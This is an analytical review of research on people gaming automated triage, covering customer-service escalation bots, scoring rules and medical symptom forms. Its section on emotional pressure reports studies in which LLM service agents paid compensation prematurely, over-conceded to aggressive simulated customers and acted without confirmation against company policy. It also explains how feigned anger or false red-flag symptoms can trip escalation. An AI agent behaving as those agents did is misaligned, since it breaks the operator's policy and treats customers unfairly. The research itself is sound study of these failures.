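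The first factor comes from memory. Suppose a bank's bot used to escalate messages that mention a "billing error" and now escalates those that mention an "unauthorised charge". Customers with real disputes keep using the old phrase until the new rule outweighs the old one in their estimate. Each one the bot turns away is a missed case, even if the new rule is the right one. After n more decisions, the new rule has a weight of about 1 − γⁿ in that estimate, so it outweighs the old one after 7 decisions if γ is 0.9 and after 69 if γ is 0.99.

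The other factor, k_in, is the largest number of different honest messages that people could turn into the same altered one. Under an open rule, people who can't pass have no reason to alter their messages, so the rejected messages are honest and the operators can learn from them. Under a hidden rule, a rejected message may have been altered by someone who guessed the rule wrong, and the operators can't tell which of up to k_in honest messages it came from.

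These are worst-case results. They assume that the operator's method involves no randomness, that some rule would get every case right, and that an adversary chooses who arrives next. They also assume that the operator learns after each decision whether it was correct, which a helpline rarely does for callers it turned away. Still, one of Shao and colleagues' algorithms offers a practical lesson. It changes the rule only after several mistakes, so that people have time to catch up. Organisations that fear gaming tend to do the opposite. Cofone and Strandburg cite a study in which Uber drivers used online communities to game the system, and Uber constantly updated it to close the loopholes. Frequent changes may stop some gaming, but they also catch out people who learned the old rule for honest reasons.

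### Withholding part of the rule

An organisation can also disclose part of its rule and hide the rest. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an organisation that announces a set of possible rules and commits to using one of them, without revealing which. Their example is a job interview that will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. A candidate who is good at both doesn't need to prepare. A candidate who is good at only one would have to learn the other to be safe, and may decide that it isn't worth the effort.

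On artificial data that suited the method, a fully disclosed rule designed to withstand gaming made the right decision in 88.4 percent of cases. Accuracy rose to 94.5 percent when people didn't know which of two rules applied, and to 99.2 percent with three. Adding more possible rules doesn't always help, because qualified people also become less sure of passing. In another simulation, the burden on them first fell as the number of possible rules grew, then rose moderately. Hiding only the cutoff achieves less, because it has the same effect as making faking harder. It discourages some gaming but doesn't raise the best accuracy the organisation can achieve.

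This result and the price of opacity rest on opposite assumptions about what people do when they are unsure. Hikri and Rosenfeld's simulated people change nothing unless the change is certain to work, while Ghalme and colleagues assume people act on their best guess. A caller who presses random digits is closer to the second assumption. Caution also matters less when faking takes almost no effort. If a bot might respond to anger, a legal phrase or a mention of illness, a caller can put all three in one message. Partial secrecy looks most useful where each signal takes real effort to produce, which is usually not true of tone and wording.

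Cofone and Strandburg, the legal scholars whose conditions for gaming appeared earlier, argue that the decision to disclose a proxy should depend on how accurate it is. An accurate proxy is usually hard to game. A charity that wants committed staff could ask for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, and few uncommitted people would do that to get the job. A single ten-hour stint is easy to fake, but it was a poor test of commitment anyway. A very inaccurate proxy wrongly rejects so many people that somebody who gets round it may well be correcting a mistake. Secrecy can be justified for proxies of middling accuracy, and is sometimes the best choice. Even then, Cofone and Strandburg want the organisation to explain why people are more likely to game the proxy than to correct its mistakes. They also suggest giving an oversight body the details withheld from the public, and they regard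 error rates as safe to disclose.

In triage, then, a bank loses little by telling customers which hard-to-invent details to include when they dispute a charge. If a list of words that count as angry becomes public, customers can easily copy them. But the list is also a crude test of need, so by Cofone and Strandburg's reasoning the bank should look for a better test instead of guarding the list.

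Disclosure can make people more cooperative. An EU directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, requires ride-hailing platforms to explain the main parameters of their automated decisions. Wang and Fielbaum simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, each controlled by a language model told to maximise its own income. When the drivers could read the rules, they declined 25 percent of offers to move to another zone, down from about 80 percent. Disclosure reduced the platform's profit by 3.7 percent if it sent drivers to places where it had just lost passengers, but did not reduce it if the platform used a forecast of demand. Drivers and platform both gain when a driver goes where the passengers are. Callers competing for a fixed number of agents share fewer interests with the helpline, so the same openness could harm it more.

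### People who miscalculate, and chatbots that advise them

In the models so far, people correctly weigh what they would gain against what they would give up, given what they know. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption with three habits from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. People feel losses more than equal gains, judge outcomes against what they expected, and overrate small chances.

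A threshold designed for callers who calculate perfectly can then be too strict. Suppose exaggerating feels twice as hard to the helpline's callers as the model assumes. They will exaggerate by at most 0.1 instead of 0.2. With the threshold at 1.0, the 100 callers with needs between 0.8 and 0.9 give up, so the threshold keeps out half of the people it was supposed to admit. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. The reverse, under-defence, happens if dread of being stuck with the bot makes a slot feel worth 1.5. Callers then exaggerate by up to 0.3, and another 100 with needs between 0.7 and 0.8 also reach the threshold.

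Lv and colleagues present a theory with computer tests, and cite Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) as evidence that real people depart substantially from the calculating model. Their paper identifies ways a threshold can fail but doesn't establish which is more common among callers. An organisation that raised its threshold because theory predicted gaming could do a lot of harm if most of its callers were honest or timid.

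Chatbots could help people respond to a hidden scoring rule more as the theory predicts. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings: hiring, loans, law school admission, personal income and public assistance. Without seeing the scoring rule, the models had to say how much effort each person should put into changing features such as education or debt. The simulation assumed that people followed the advice exactly. In most settings, average scores rose about as much as they did for the theory's strategic agents, who responded to the real rule. With GPT-5's advice, they rose more than the theory's agents' scores in two of the five settings. The models also spread effort more evenly across features than those agents did, and varied their advice more from person to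 person.

That weakens the case for secrecy, because a general-purpose model can often predict what a sensible rule would reward. But it is common knowledge that lenders look at debt and income, while a bot's rule of offering a human after three repetitions is harder to guess unless the vendor has documented it. Much of the advice in the simulations was also to improve something real, such as education, which has no equivalent in triage. A caller who follows a chatbot's advice mostly changes the words or lets the chatbot write the complaint. There is little evidence yet on how many people do this. In Parloa's survey, 9.6 percent said their first step with a customer service problem was to ask ChatGPT, Claude or something similar, but they may have wanted a solution rather than better wording.

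### Who learns first

Trial and error favours people who contact an organisation often. A habitual complainer gets dozens of chances to see what works, while somebody reporting a death to a bank may call only once. People can also learn from their friends' results. Ghalme and colleagues used the social network on the Prosper site to simulate borrowers who learned from the applications of their friends and their friends' friends. One simulated borrower would have been approved on her true details, but all but one of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused. Another was close enough to approval for a change to be worthwhile, but she had few connections, overestimated what it would take and didn't try. When simulated borrowers had seen only a handful of decisions, the hidden rule refused roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the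 open rule would have approved.

Publishing the rule would have helped both of those borrowers, but it doesn't help everyone equally. Cofone and Strandburg warn that socially dominant groups are often better equipped to exploit what an organisation discloses, which can widen the gap between them and other people, at least until the rule improves. Chatbots may narrow that gap, because anyone who can describe their problem to one can now get advice that once required a well-informed friend. Many of Kristen Dama's legal aid clients can't do that, and would have as much trouble with an advice chatbot as with Social Security's.

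## Performing anger to trigger escalation in customer service

What a customer gains by feigning anger at a bot depends on how the software rates anger and how the human agent who takes over treats the customer.

### How software turns anger into a handover

An emotional trigger escalates a conversation when a rating of how angry or frustrated the customer seems crosses a threshold. On phone calls, software can rate a transcript, and in principle it can also use the loudness or pitch of the voice. The rating can come from a list of words, a classifier trained on past conversations, or a language model given written instructions.

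Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) print one such set of instructions in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. They used it to analyse chats at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, rather than to run the company's escalation trigger, but it shows how such a rating works. A language model rates the anger in a customer's first message from 1 to 5. "Why can I not order?" gets a 2, a threat to complain gets a 4, and calling the company scammers gets a 5. The model rates urgency separately, from 1 to 3. In one example, "Your trash platform is a scam" gets the highest rating for anger and the lowest for urgency. A gatekeeper that used only the anger rating would escalate this customer ahead of somebody who calmly explains that a payment has to go through before a meeting.

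Politeness can also hide frustration. When a customer wrote "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?", referring to a promotion, the model rated the message as neutral, while human reviewers detected mild frustration. Wang and colleagues think the greeting caused the error.

Intercom's anger rule is a text-based trigger of this kind, and Alibaba used one too. Alibaba's algorithm monitored the AI's chats for signs of frustration and passed control to a worker when it detected a high risk of failure. It also looked for doubts about the service, so a customer may have been able to trigger it by calmly asking whether they were talking to a machine. Wang and colleagues only outline the algorithm and don't give the threshold.

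The belief that phone menus detect swearing and respond by transferring the caller to an agent is closer to folklore than to established fact. Parloa's survey found that people do swear at automated systems, but the evidence that it gets them through is anecdotal. A caller who swears and then reaches an agent will naturally credit the swearing, but the menu may have transferred the call because it failed to recognise an answer. Any other unrecognised response would then have worked just as well. Some phone systems may detect anger, but callers can't tell whether they have reached one.

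A high anger rating may not lead to a person. Saïd Business School's *Latest FOMI's study on humanised chatbots* summarises research on nearly 35,000 chat sessions, along with experiments on mock customer service. Bots with human names and faces made angry customers angrier because the bots raised expectations they couldn't meet. The researchers advise companies to detect anger before the chat begins and give angry customers a less humanlike bot. At a company that took this advice, a customer who feigned anger would get the less humanlike bot.

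### The Alibaba experiment

The most detailed evidence on what follows an emotional escalation comes from Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. Wang and colleagues report a field experiment there in August 2024, covering 680,676 chats and 647 customer service workers, all remote gig workers. Alibaba randomly assigned the workers to two groups. For the first two weeks, everyone worked as usual. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them supervised an AI agent that handled certain standard requests, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Standard requests made up only 5.8 percent of all chats, so even the supervisors handled most of their chats themselves.

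The supervisors could take over from the AI at any time. Two algorithms also escalated chats to them, one that detected frustration and one that detected requests the AI could not handle.

Across all chats, the AI shortened the average conversation by about 3 percent and did not clearly change ratings or repeat contacts. Chats about standard requests became about a sixth shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by 0.091 points in the chats that supervisors still handled alone, perhaps because the supervisors switched between conversations less often.

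These results come from comparing randomly assigned groups, but Wang and colleagues had to use matching to study the different kinds of escalation. They paired each of 11,069 chats that the AI had handled with a chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The chats in each pair were similar in the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the anger and urgency of the first message.

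| How the chat reached a human | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within a week | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6 percentage points | −0.928 |
| Supervisor chose to step in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
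| It never did | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.858 |

In Wang and colleagues' data, emotional escalations took about 50 percent longer than the matched chats. They report 40.8 percent, but that figure is a coefficient of 0.408 on the logarithm of duration, which has to be exponentiated to give the percentage change. The table converts all four durations the same way.

Workers also put less effort into these conversations. After an emotional escalation they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model rated the workers in the transcripts as proactive in 44 percent of emotional escalations and 57.5 percent of technical ones. They asked for less information and offered vaguer solutions, but showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers stop trying when a conversation looks beyond repair, and compare this to learned helplessness,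 in which people give up after finding that their efforts change nothing.

The loss of effort is modest, about one message in nine. The workers' share of the back-and-forth fell much further, from 65 percent to 43 percent, but that partly reflects how late they arrived. Pay may have mattered too. Alibaba multiplied the pay for ordinary chats by a quality bonus but apparently paid for standard requests by volume alone, which gave workers little financial reason to put extra effort into them. Pay can't explain why workers tried harder after technical escalations, but a company with different incentives might see more effort after both kinds of escalation.

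A larger problem is that matching can make two chats look alike at the start, but the customers in the emotional group became frustrated later, and many of their matched counterparts may not have. Some of these frustrated customers would probably have lost patience with a human too. The 0.928-point fall in ratings therefore combines the effects of the AI's failure, the late handover and whatever made these customers or their problems difficult. It is also based on only 446 rated chats. Ratings from customers who never reached a human were lower than their counterparts' by almost as much, 0.858 points, so much of the dissatisfaction may come from dealing with the AI. The rise in repeat contacts is harder to explain that way, because chats that stayed with the AI showed no such rise.

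Wang and colleagues did not ask whether any of the anger was feigned. Most of it was probably real, because the system was a few months old and handled few chats, so customers had little chance to learn what the system responded to.

### A gate that opens late

Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after frustration had built up. Technical escalations and voluntary takeovers came earlier, while customers were still fairly calm. Wang and colleagues conclude that timing largely determines whether a worker can rescue the conversation.

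Anger can therefore get customers a human, but a less engaged one. If the system escalates only when customers are angry, a polite customer with a problem the AI can neither solve nor recognise as unsolvable stays with the AI until they lose their temper. The worker then takes over a conversation with a long record of failure.

A customer who feigns anger in the first message could reach a worker early, without going through a failed exchange first. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if timing matters as much as Wang and colleagues think, they could get better help than a customer whose anger is real.

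Giving angry customers worse service would discourage people from faking anger only if the service were much worse. In the earlier helpline example, a caller had reason to exaggerate by up to 0.2 to get a slot worth 1. If anger led to a less helpful agent, worth 0.9, that limit would fall only to 0.18. Service bad enough to deter fakers would also punish customers who were genuinely angry.

Wang and colleagues suggest training the algorithm to detect frustration sooner. Honest customers would wait less, but a milder performance of anger would also trigger escalation. A trigger based on what the customer asks for is harder to exploit with tone. Customers could still game it by inventing a problem the AI doesn't handle, but they would have to explain it to the worker.

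### Whether people give more to angry customers

Anger can also affect what a human agent offers after taking over. In experiments, Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004) found that negotiators conceded more to an opponent who expressed anger. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) point out that participants in such studies could not walk away without a deal. Real disputes often end without one. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) analyses a large collection of disputes between buyers and sellers. When sellers answered anger with anger, both sides grew angrier and the dispute ended in deadlock, but when sellers stayed calm, the buyers' anger faded and they tended to settle.

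How angry a customer sounds also matters, and the effect differs between staff. In *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease* (2019), Glikson, Rees and colleagues asked 157 business students in Israel and Singapore to play a bank employee answering a complaint about fees. The customer wrote that he was "really angry" in both versions of the complaint, and the more intense version added "How dare you!" and many exclamation marks.

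| | Average offer to the less angry customer | Average offer to the angrier customer |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | $132 | $259 |
| Singapore | $218 | $76 |

Glikson and colleagues attribute the difference to power distance, or how much people accept inequalities of status. They found a similar split among 131 MBA students at a US university. Students who accepted hierarchy less tended to see the intense anger as a threat and paid more, while those who accepted it more tended to see it as inappropriate and paid less. When the researchers made the anger less threatening in another study, even people who accepted hierarchy less gave more to the milder customer.

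Since neither complaint was calm, these experiments can show only whether extra anger helps a customer, not whether any anger does. The participants were also spending an imaginary company's money. Glikson and colleagues cite negotiation research by Adam and Brett (2018), which included a calm condition and found that mild or moderate anger won more concessions than either no anger or intense anger. A customer who performs rage may therefore get less than one who performs milder anger.

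Faking anger can also backfire. In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013) found that people negotiating face to face demanded more from someone who faked anger than from someone who showed no emotion. In a second experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool—If It's Real*, participants watched videos of an actor playing a car buyer. Those who saw faked anger asked for a higher price than those who saw a neutral buyer, and those who saw real anger asked for the lowest price. Côté and colleagues concluded that faked anger made people trust the buyer less, while real anger made him seem tough.

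*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna et al., 2016) reports four later studies in which faking anger brought little immediate benefit and lasting disadvantages. These disadvantages, which the paper calls "blowback", affect how the two sides carry out a deal and interact afterwards.

These findings may not apply to bots. In both of Côté and colleagues' experiments, people could see the person who was faking. A typed message has no strained expression to give the writer away, and a bot's anger rating doesn't fall because the customer seems insincere. Customers can also drop the act once they reach a person, and blowback matters less when they will probably never deal with the same agent again. Faked anger may therefore work better for getting past a bot than for bargaining with a human agent.

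### What customers learn when complaints get answers

Companies can encourage complaints by responding to them. In *The Squeaky Wheel Gets the Grease*, Ma, Sun and Kekre (2015) studied customers who complained to or complimented a company on Twitter. Their statistical model separates how customers feel about the company from other reasons for speaking up, such as wanting redress. This matters because a response might reduce complaints by making a customer happier, or increase them by teaching the customer that complaining gets results.

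*Beware Twitter's Squeaky Wheel Trap*, a summary from the Robert H. Smith School of Business at Ma's university, reports that helping people who complained improved their relationship with the company but also made them more likely to complain again than others who felt similarly about the company. The net effect was positive, even when judged by complaints alone. A manager who saw only the additional complaints would underestimate the benefit of helping.

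In *Chronic Complainers or Increased Awareness?*, Sun, Gao and Rui (2021) examined 40 airlines on Twitter and also found that more responses caused more complaints. They gave a more innocent explanation, that customers learn the channel exists when they see the company helping other people in public. They found no sign that responses were creating chronic complainers. Sun and Gao (2021) develop the awareness explanation further in *Does active service intervention drive more complaints on social media*.

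On either account, people learned that speaking up gets attention, but that isn't evidence of gaming. An airline passenger with a lost bag who complains on Twitter because it worked for somebody else is reporting a real problem through a faster channel. Triage has a problem when customers learn that an angry tone gets attention, because anyone can copy it. On Twitter, thousands of people at once can learn from a company's public replies which complaints it answers.

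### Emotional pressure on AI agents

An AI agent that can grant refunds or discounts gives customers a reason to perform anger even if they never reach a human. Researchers have begun to test how such agents respond to emotional customers, mostly by having another language model play the customer.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceBench, the test closest to real customer service. Its 2,500 scenarios are built from real complaints on Twitter (now X) and involve airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. The simulated customer reveals details gradually, so the agent has to ask questions to find out what went wrong, but agents often offered compensation instead. Three models were examined more closely, and each made its first offer within two turns in at least 79 percent of conversations. On average,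 the customer had told only about a fifth to a quarter of the story by then.

An agent that pays this early has little basis for telling a serious complaint from an exaggerated one. Most models still offered more for more serious kinds of complaint, so they could recognise severity to some extent. Ng and colleagues also varied the customers' communication style and found that very aggressive customers could push agents into conceding too much. With passive customers, the agents often failed to take the initiative. This is unfair to customers who understate their problems, because they get too little help while forceful customers get too much.

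In *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), AI buyers and sellers haggled over 350 consumer products, with instructions to act out one of five emotions or none. Sellers cut their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers as for neutral ones. But angry buyers closed a deal in only 0.39 percent of negotiations, compared with 15.33 percent for neutral buyers and 28.91 percent for happy ones.

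Anger may have moved the sellers despite the low deal rate. The buyer decided whether to accept, and buyers told to be angry rejected the offer in 87 percent of negotiations. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was also too low for any acceptable deal. A human who was only performing anger could stop and take the discount, so the speed of the price cuts is more relevant to gaming than the deal rate. However, angry negotiations were also shorter, which may exaggerate that speed if sellers made their biggest cuts early. The models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently.

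*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 580 tasks with simulated customers who showed anger, fear, disgust, sadness or enjoyment. The best model completed 55.9 percent of tasks on average, and no model completed more than about a third of them on all three attempts. Agents also broke company policy, for example by acting without the customer's confirmation. But the study measured whether agents completed the task correctly, so a failure could mean either that the agent refused a legitimate request or that it gave in to an unjustified one. When a different language model played the customers, the best average rose to 78.6 percent, which suggests that such results depend heavily on which model plays the customer.

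These tests suggest that pressure can sway some agents, but they don't measure how often real customers feign emotion or how much a company loses when they do. Ng and colleagues cut the average compensation a small model offered by almost half by training it on examples of good complaint handling and then on pairs of better and worse responses. Its score for treating customers fairly rose from 2.95 to 3.58 out of 5.

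## Exaggerating and minimising symptoms on medical triage forms

Patients have reasons both to exaggerate and to minimise their symptoms. If they exaggerate too much in order to see a general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, they may be told to go to hospital instead. This differs from customer service, where someone who overdoes their anger with a bot may still reach the agent they wanted.

### From answers to a disposition

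A medical triage form ends in a disposition, which is advice on where to seek care and how soon. NHS 111 online, the urgent-care website of England's National Health Service (NHS), uses the same clinical algorithms as the NHS 111 phone line. On the phone, an adviser who usually has no clinical training asks the caller the questions (Sampson, Knowles and Long, 2024, *How could online NHS 111 reduce demand for the telephone NHS 111*). Patients who use the website answer the questions alone.

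Medical triage forms rely heavily on red-flag questions, which are about symptoms that could mean an emergency. A single "yes" to one of these can determine where the form sends the patient, whatever else they report. The other answers determine which questions come next, so a patient with a cough gets different questions from one with a rash. The first question on a simple headache form might be whether the pain came on suddenly and is the worst the patient has ever had. If the patient answers "yes", the form sends them to the emergency department. Otherwise, the next question is how long the headache has lasted, and the form recommends a GP for one that has gone on for weeks and painkillers for one that began that morning. A patient whose headache began that morning would therefore be sent to hospital, rather than told to take painkillers, if they changed their first answer to "yes".

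*eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* (Turnbull, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) gives the outcomes of all 661,987 sessions completed in April 2024.

| Disposition | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Ambulance | 10% |
| Emergency treatment | 11% |
| Primary care, such as a GP | 43% |
| Prescription | 15% |
| Dental care | 6% |
| Another service | 7% |
| Self-care | 8% |

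A fifth of sessions on a site meant for non-emergencies ended in an ambulance or emergency treatment. Some caution is sensible, because people do bring dangerous symptoms to the site. Turnbull and colleagues also surveyed 2,754 adults, and 70 percent of those who gave a definite answer said they would be likely to use the site for severe chest pain that goes away after a few minutes.

GP practices use a wider range of forms. Some run an algorithm like the one behind NHS 111. Others only collect answers or free text and forward them to staff, who do the triage.

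### Why the best answer lies in the middle

The helpline in the earlier example had one threshold, which everyone wanted to be above, but a medical form has at least two. Suppose a form turns answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3 lead to self-care, 4 to 7 to a GP appointment, and 8 or more to hospital. A patient who wants to see a GP and doesn't believe they are in danger values the appointment at 1, self-care at 0.2 and a long wait in an emergency department at 0.1. The effort or discomfort of changing the score by one point in either direction subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome.

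| Honest score | Payoff from honesty | Best score to present | Payoff from presenting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.8 |

The patient at 2 exaggerates and the patient at 9 minimises, each by just enough to get into the middle band. Both are gaming the form to get an appointment that honest answers would not have given them. The first patient takes up a doctor's time with a minor problem, while the second may wait days for an appointment with a condition that needed treatment within hours. The payoff of 0.8 reflects what the second patient believes, and the form exists partly because patients' beliefs can be wrong.

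Red-flag questions make exaggeration risky for anyone who doesn't know which symptoms are red flags. Suppose the patient at 2 adds a symptom that has probability p of being one. The expected payoff is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.1 − 0.2, which is higher than the 0.2 from honesty as long as p is below two-thirds. A patient who values the outcomes this way therefore does better by exaggerating, even if the claim is slightly more likely than not to send them to the emergency department unnecessarily. For a patient who dreads the emergency department, exaggerating would be worthwhile only at a lower p.

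The second threshold also keeps reports of the most serious symptoms fairly believable. Unlike the helpline's callers, patients who want a GP have little reason to claim maximum urgency, because reporting crushing chest pain leads to an ambulance. The form is least reliable in the middle of the urgency range, where real GP cases mix with milder and more serious ones.

### Patients who exaggerate

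In 2017 the clinical commissioning groups of north-west London, the local NHS bodies that then paid for health services, considered a symptom checker from the company Babylon. Its chatbot would question patients and direct those who didn't need a GP to a pharmacist or self-care. The Independent's *GP patients expected to overplay symptoms on NHS chatbot* quotes a report from the groups' board. According to the report, patients might use the app mainly because they thought it would get them a GP appointment faster, and focus groups had raised "a risk of some people gaming the symptom checker" to get one. The board's minutes recorded that this "significantly reduced the intended benefit", and the groups dropped the plan.

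Accounts differ on how far the plan got. An earlier version of the board report described a full test. Babylon called that report "factually incorrect and deeply misleading", and said no pilot took place and nobody had signed an agreement for one. The commissioners' spokesperson also said they had decided against a pilot, but confirmed that some people had said they would try to use the app to get an appointment sooner.

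The episode is therefore evidence only of how people expected to use a symptom checker, not of how they used one. The Independent reported that patients "admitted" they would exaggerate, which is a stronger claim than the board report's "risk of some people" doing so. Still, the commissioners gave this risk as a reason for stopping. If an app offers a quicker route to the same scarce appointments, patients have a reason to use it to get one sooner, and the app becomes less able to divert mild cases.

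Some patients interviewed for *Access to general practice appointments and sustainable change* (Atherton, Eccles and colleagues, 2025) said they had exaggerated symptoms to get an appointment. The researchers spent four to eight weeks in each of eight English practices between November 2022 and February 2024, and interviewed 74 patients and 70 staff. Atherton and colleagues don't say how many patients reported exaggerating, or whether these patients did so on a form or to a receptionist.

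A possible cause is that practices had restricted advance booking, partly because patients often missed appointments made far ahead. This restriction increased demand for urgent appointments. Without routine appointments to book, a patient with an ordinary problem can either wait and try again or call the problem urgent. Human gatekeepers respond to displays of need too. A supervisor at one practice sometimes released an appointment when receptionists reported that a patient had been crying.

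In *Total triage as an antidote to selfish patients*, the GP Zoe Rog describes how patients responded to online triage at her practice in Cheshire, which has about 14,000 patients and had used the system for a few months. When staff asked further questions, some patients responded by "enthusiastically claiming to have red flag symptoms that they do not have". The practice then directed them to the emergency department instead of giving them the urgent GP appointment they had expected. Others gave very little information and, when offered a routine appointment, submitted a new request complaining that it wasn't urgent.

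Rog gives no numbers and doesn't explain how the practice established that the symptoms were false. Patients can learn what to claim from a follow-up question about chest pain, but an honest patient can also be reminded of a symptom they had left out. In both cases, the practice sees a symptom that the patient reported only when asked about it.

A patient can get an appointment by being unclear. In *Unintended consequences of online consultations* (Turner, Morris and colleagues, 2021), a GP recalled an email from a patient whose history the GP couldn't make sense of, so the patient got an appointment the next day. The GP thought this was clinically appropriate but worried about patients who were trying to get through by phone. Nothing suggests that the patient was vague on purpose. But a cautious reader who can't rule out a serious problem will often want to see the patient, so a less scrupulous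 patient could get an appointment by being vague, without saying anything false.

### Patients who minimise

There is less evidence that patients deliberately minimise their symptoms, although the incentive is clear. A patient who learns that certain answers lead to a referral to the emergency department can change those answers so they can still see their GP.

Whether leaving out a symptom does harm depends on how good the form is. If the form sends people to hospital for trivial reasons, the omission may correct its mistake. But a patient can't easily tell an excessive warning from a justified one. Someone who has had the same chest pain ten times without harm has some reason to think the form is wrong, but is also the sort of person who could have a heart attack the eleventh time. A GP who reads the form can't know what the patient left out.

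Other patients play down their symptoms without thinking about the outcome. Rog mentions people who "don't like to bother anyone", and thinks online triage helps her practice spot them. Sampson and colleagues, who interviewed 32 users of NHS 111 online and 16 NHS 111 staff, heard from users who preferred the website because they didn't want to waste a health professional's time. The form gives these patients the same answer as somebody who left out a symptom on purpose.

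None of these sources measures how common gaming is. The Babylon focus groups made predictions, Rog gives one doctor's impressions, and the patients in Atherton and colleagues' practices described their own behaviour to interviewers. People may hide such behaviour, or overstate it if they are proud of having beaten the system. Researchers could measure gaming by having clinicians promptly assess a random sample of patients and comparing the findings with the forms, although a mismatch would not prove that the patient had lied.

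### False alarms from honest answers

Forms also produce many false alarms when patients don't exaggerate. Turner and colleagues interviewed 19 patients and 18 practice staff in 2019 and early 2020, and one of the practices used a form with an automated triage algorithm. A GP there called its safety mechanisms "overly cautious" because minor problems came through as needing an appointment. The practice manager said the software also flagged patients who reported slightly low mood when they "were just a bit blue in the middle of the night". It classed them as safeguarding cases, a category for people at risk of abuse, neglect or serious harm. The manager said these patients hadn't wanted an appointment, but clinicians had to follow up each alert.

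The patients in this account described mild problems accurately, without feigning suicidality, and the software overrated the severity. An organisation that used false alarms to measure gaming would have counted all of them as cheats. However, the account comes from two staff members at a single practice where few patients used the form. It is also easy to call an alert unnecessary in hindsight, but low mood at three in the morning is sometimes the first sign of something worse.

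This kind of caution also gives patients a reason to minimise their symptoms. If mild complaints often lead to an alert or a trip to hospital, patients may learn to leave out details, including important ones.

Questions that don't fit the patient also cause errors. Sampson and colleagues interviewed NHS 111 online users, and almost half thought the questions were badly worded, too general or irrelevant. One user with a sore throat was worried because they had asthma, but found nowhere to mention it. Another couldn't say whether a cough was new, because it might have been an old one coming back. When neither "yes" nor "no" is true, an honest patient has to give a wrong answer, which can change what care the form recommends.

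Staff on the phone line could sometimes correct inaccurate online answers. A nurse described asking callers whether they had understood the question when they had reported very bad chest pain online but spoke fluently and weren't gasping for air. This is a check in the sense used here, because it takes resources to find out whether a claim is true. It is imperfect, since a calm voice doesn't rule out a heart attack, and it took staff time that the website was supposed to save.

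### Speculative use and second attempts

People can try things out on a website without having to explain themselves to somebody, as they would on the phone. Sampson and colleagues found that users treated NHS 111 online as "disposable", and one user described it as the next thing to Googling. Some went through the questions out of interest, and some used the website then phoned anyway, or did both at once. Staff described people who completed the form late in the evening, went to sleep and missed the call back. One staff member worried about patients who had reported taking several kinds of pain relief and then didn't answer the phone.

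Speculative use makes the form's answers less reliable even when nobody intends to deceive, because a person who is only curious has less reason to answer each question carefully. In a survey from the same research project, 67 percent of online users followed the advice, compared with a reported 88 percent of telephone users. Casual use could explain that gap, but lower trust in a computer's advice could explain it equally well.

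Repeated attempts would be a more direct sign of gaming, but neither of these NHS 111 studies counted them. Of the 32 users Sampson and colleagues interviewed, 26 were using the website for the first time. Turnbull and colleagues found in their survey that 69 percent of people who had used NHS 111 online had also used the phone line, compared with 47 percent of those who had not. But they asked whether people had ever used the phone line, so the online and phone contacts could have been years apart and about different illnesses.

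The NHS could presumably find many repeat attempts in its own records by looking for sessions from the same person within an hour or so. Interpreting them would be harder, because some patients start again after misreading a question or when they begin to feel worse. A run of attempts would be more suspicious if only the red-flag answers changed and the run stopped once the patient was offered a GP appointment.

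### When a language model reads the message

A language model reading free text may respond to a patient's tone, spelling and style as well as their symptoms, whereas a tick-box form records the same "yes" however the patient feels. MIT News reports that health facilities around the world already use language models to triage patient messages.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the style of a patient's message changes the medical advice language models give. The researchers took about 200 patient questions, some from Reddit and some written to accompany invented cancer records, and altered each while trying to keep the medical facts the same. A language model made the wording more dramatic or more hesitant, and simple code added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces. Four models then answered every version three times. Models often answer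 identical messages differently, so the researchers subtracted that variation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change then affected how often the models advised patients to manage at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice shifted to managing at home | Shifted to managing at home, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
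| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Dramatic wording had the largest effect, and it often reduced the care recommended. A patient who exaggerated could therefore have been advised to stay at home. But Gourabathina and colleagues reported separate figures only for reductions, which they considered more dangerous than increases, so the table doesn't show how often dramatic wording led to more care. They also warn that their results show instability in the advice and shouldn't be used to predict which way a particular style will push it. The last column covers only messages for which they had a clinician's answer to compare.

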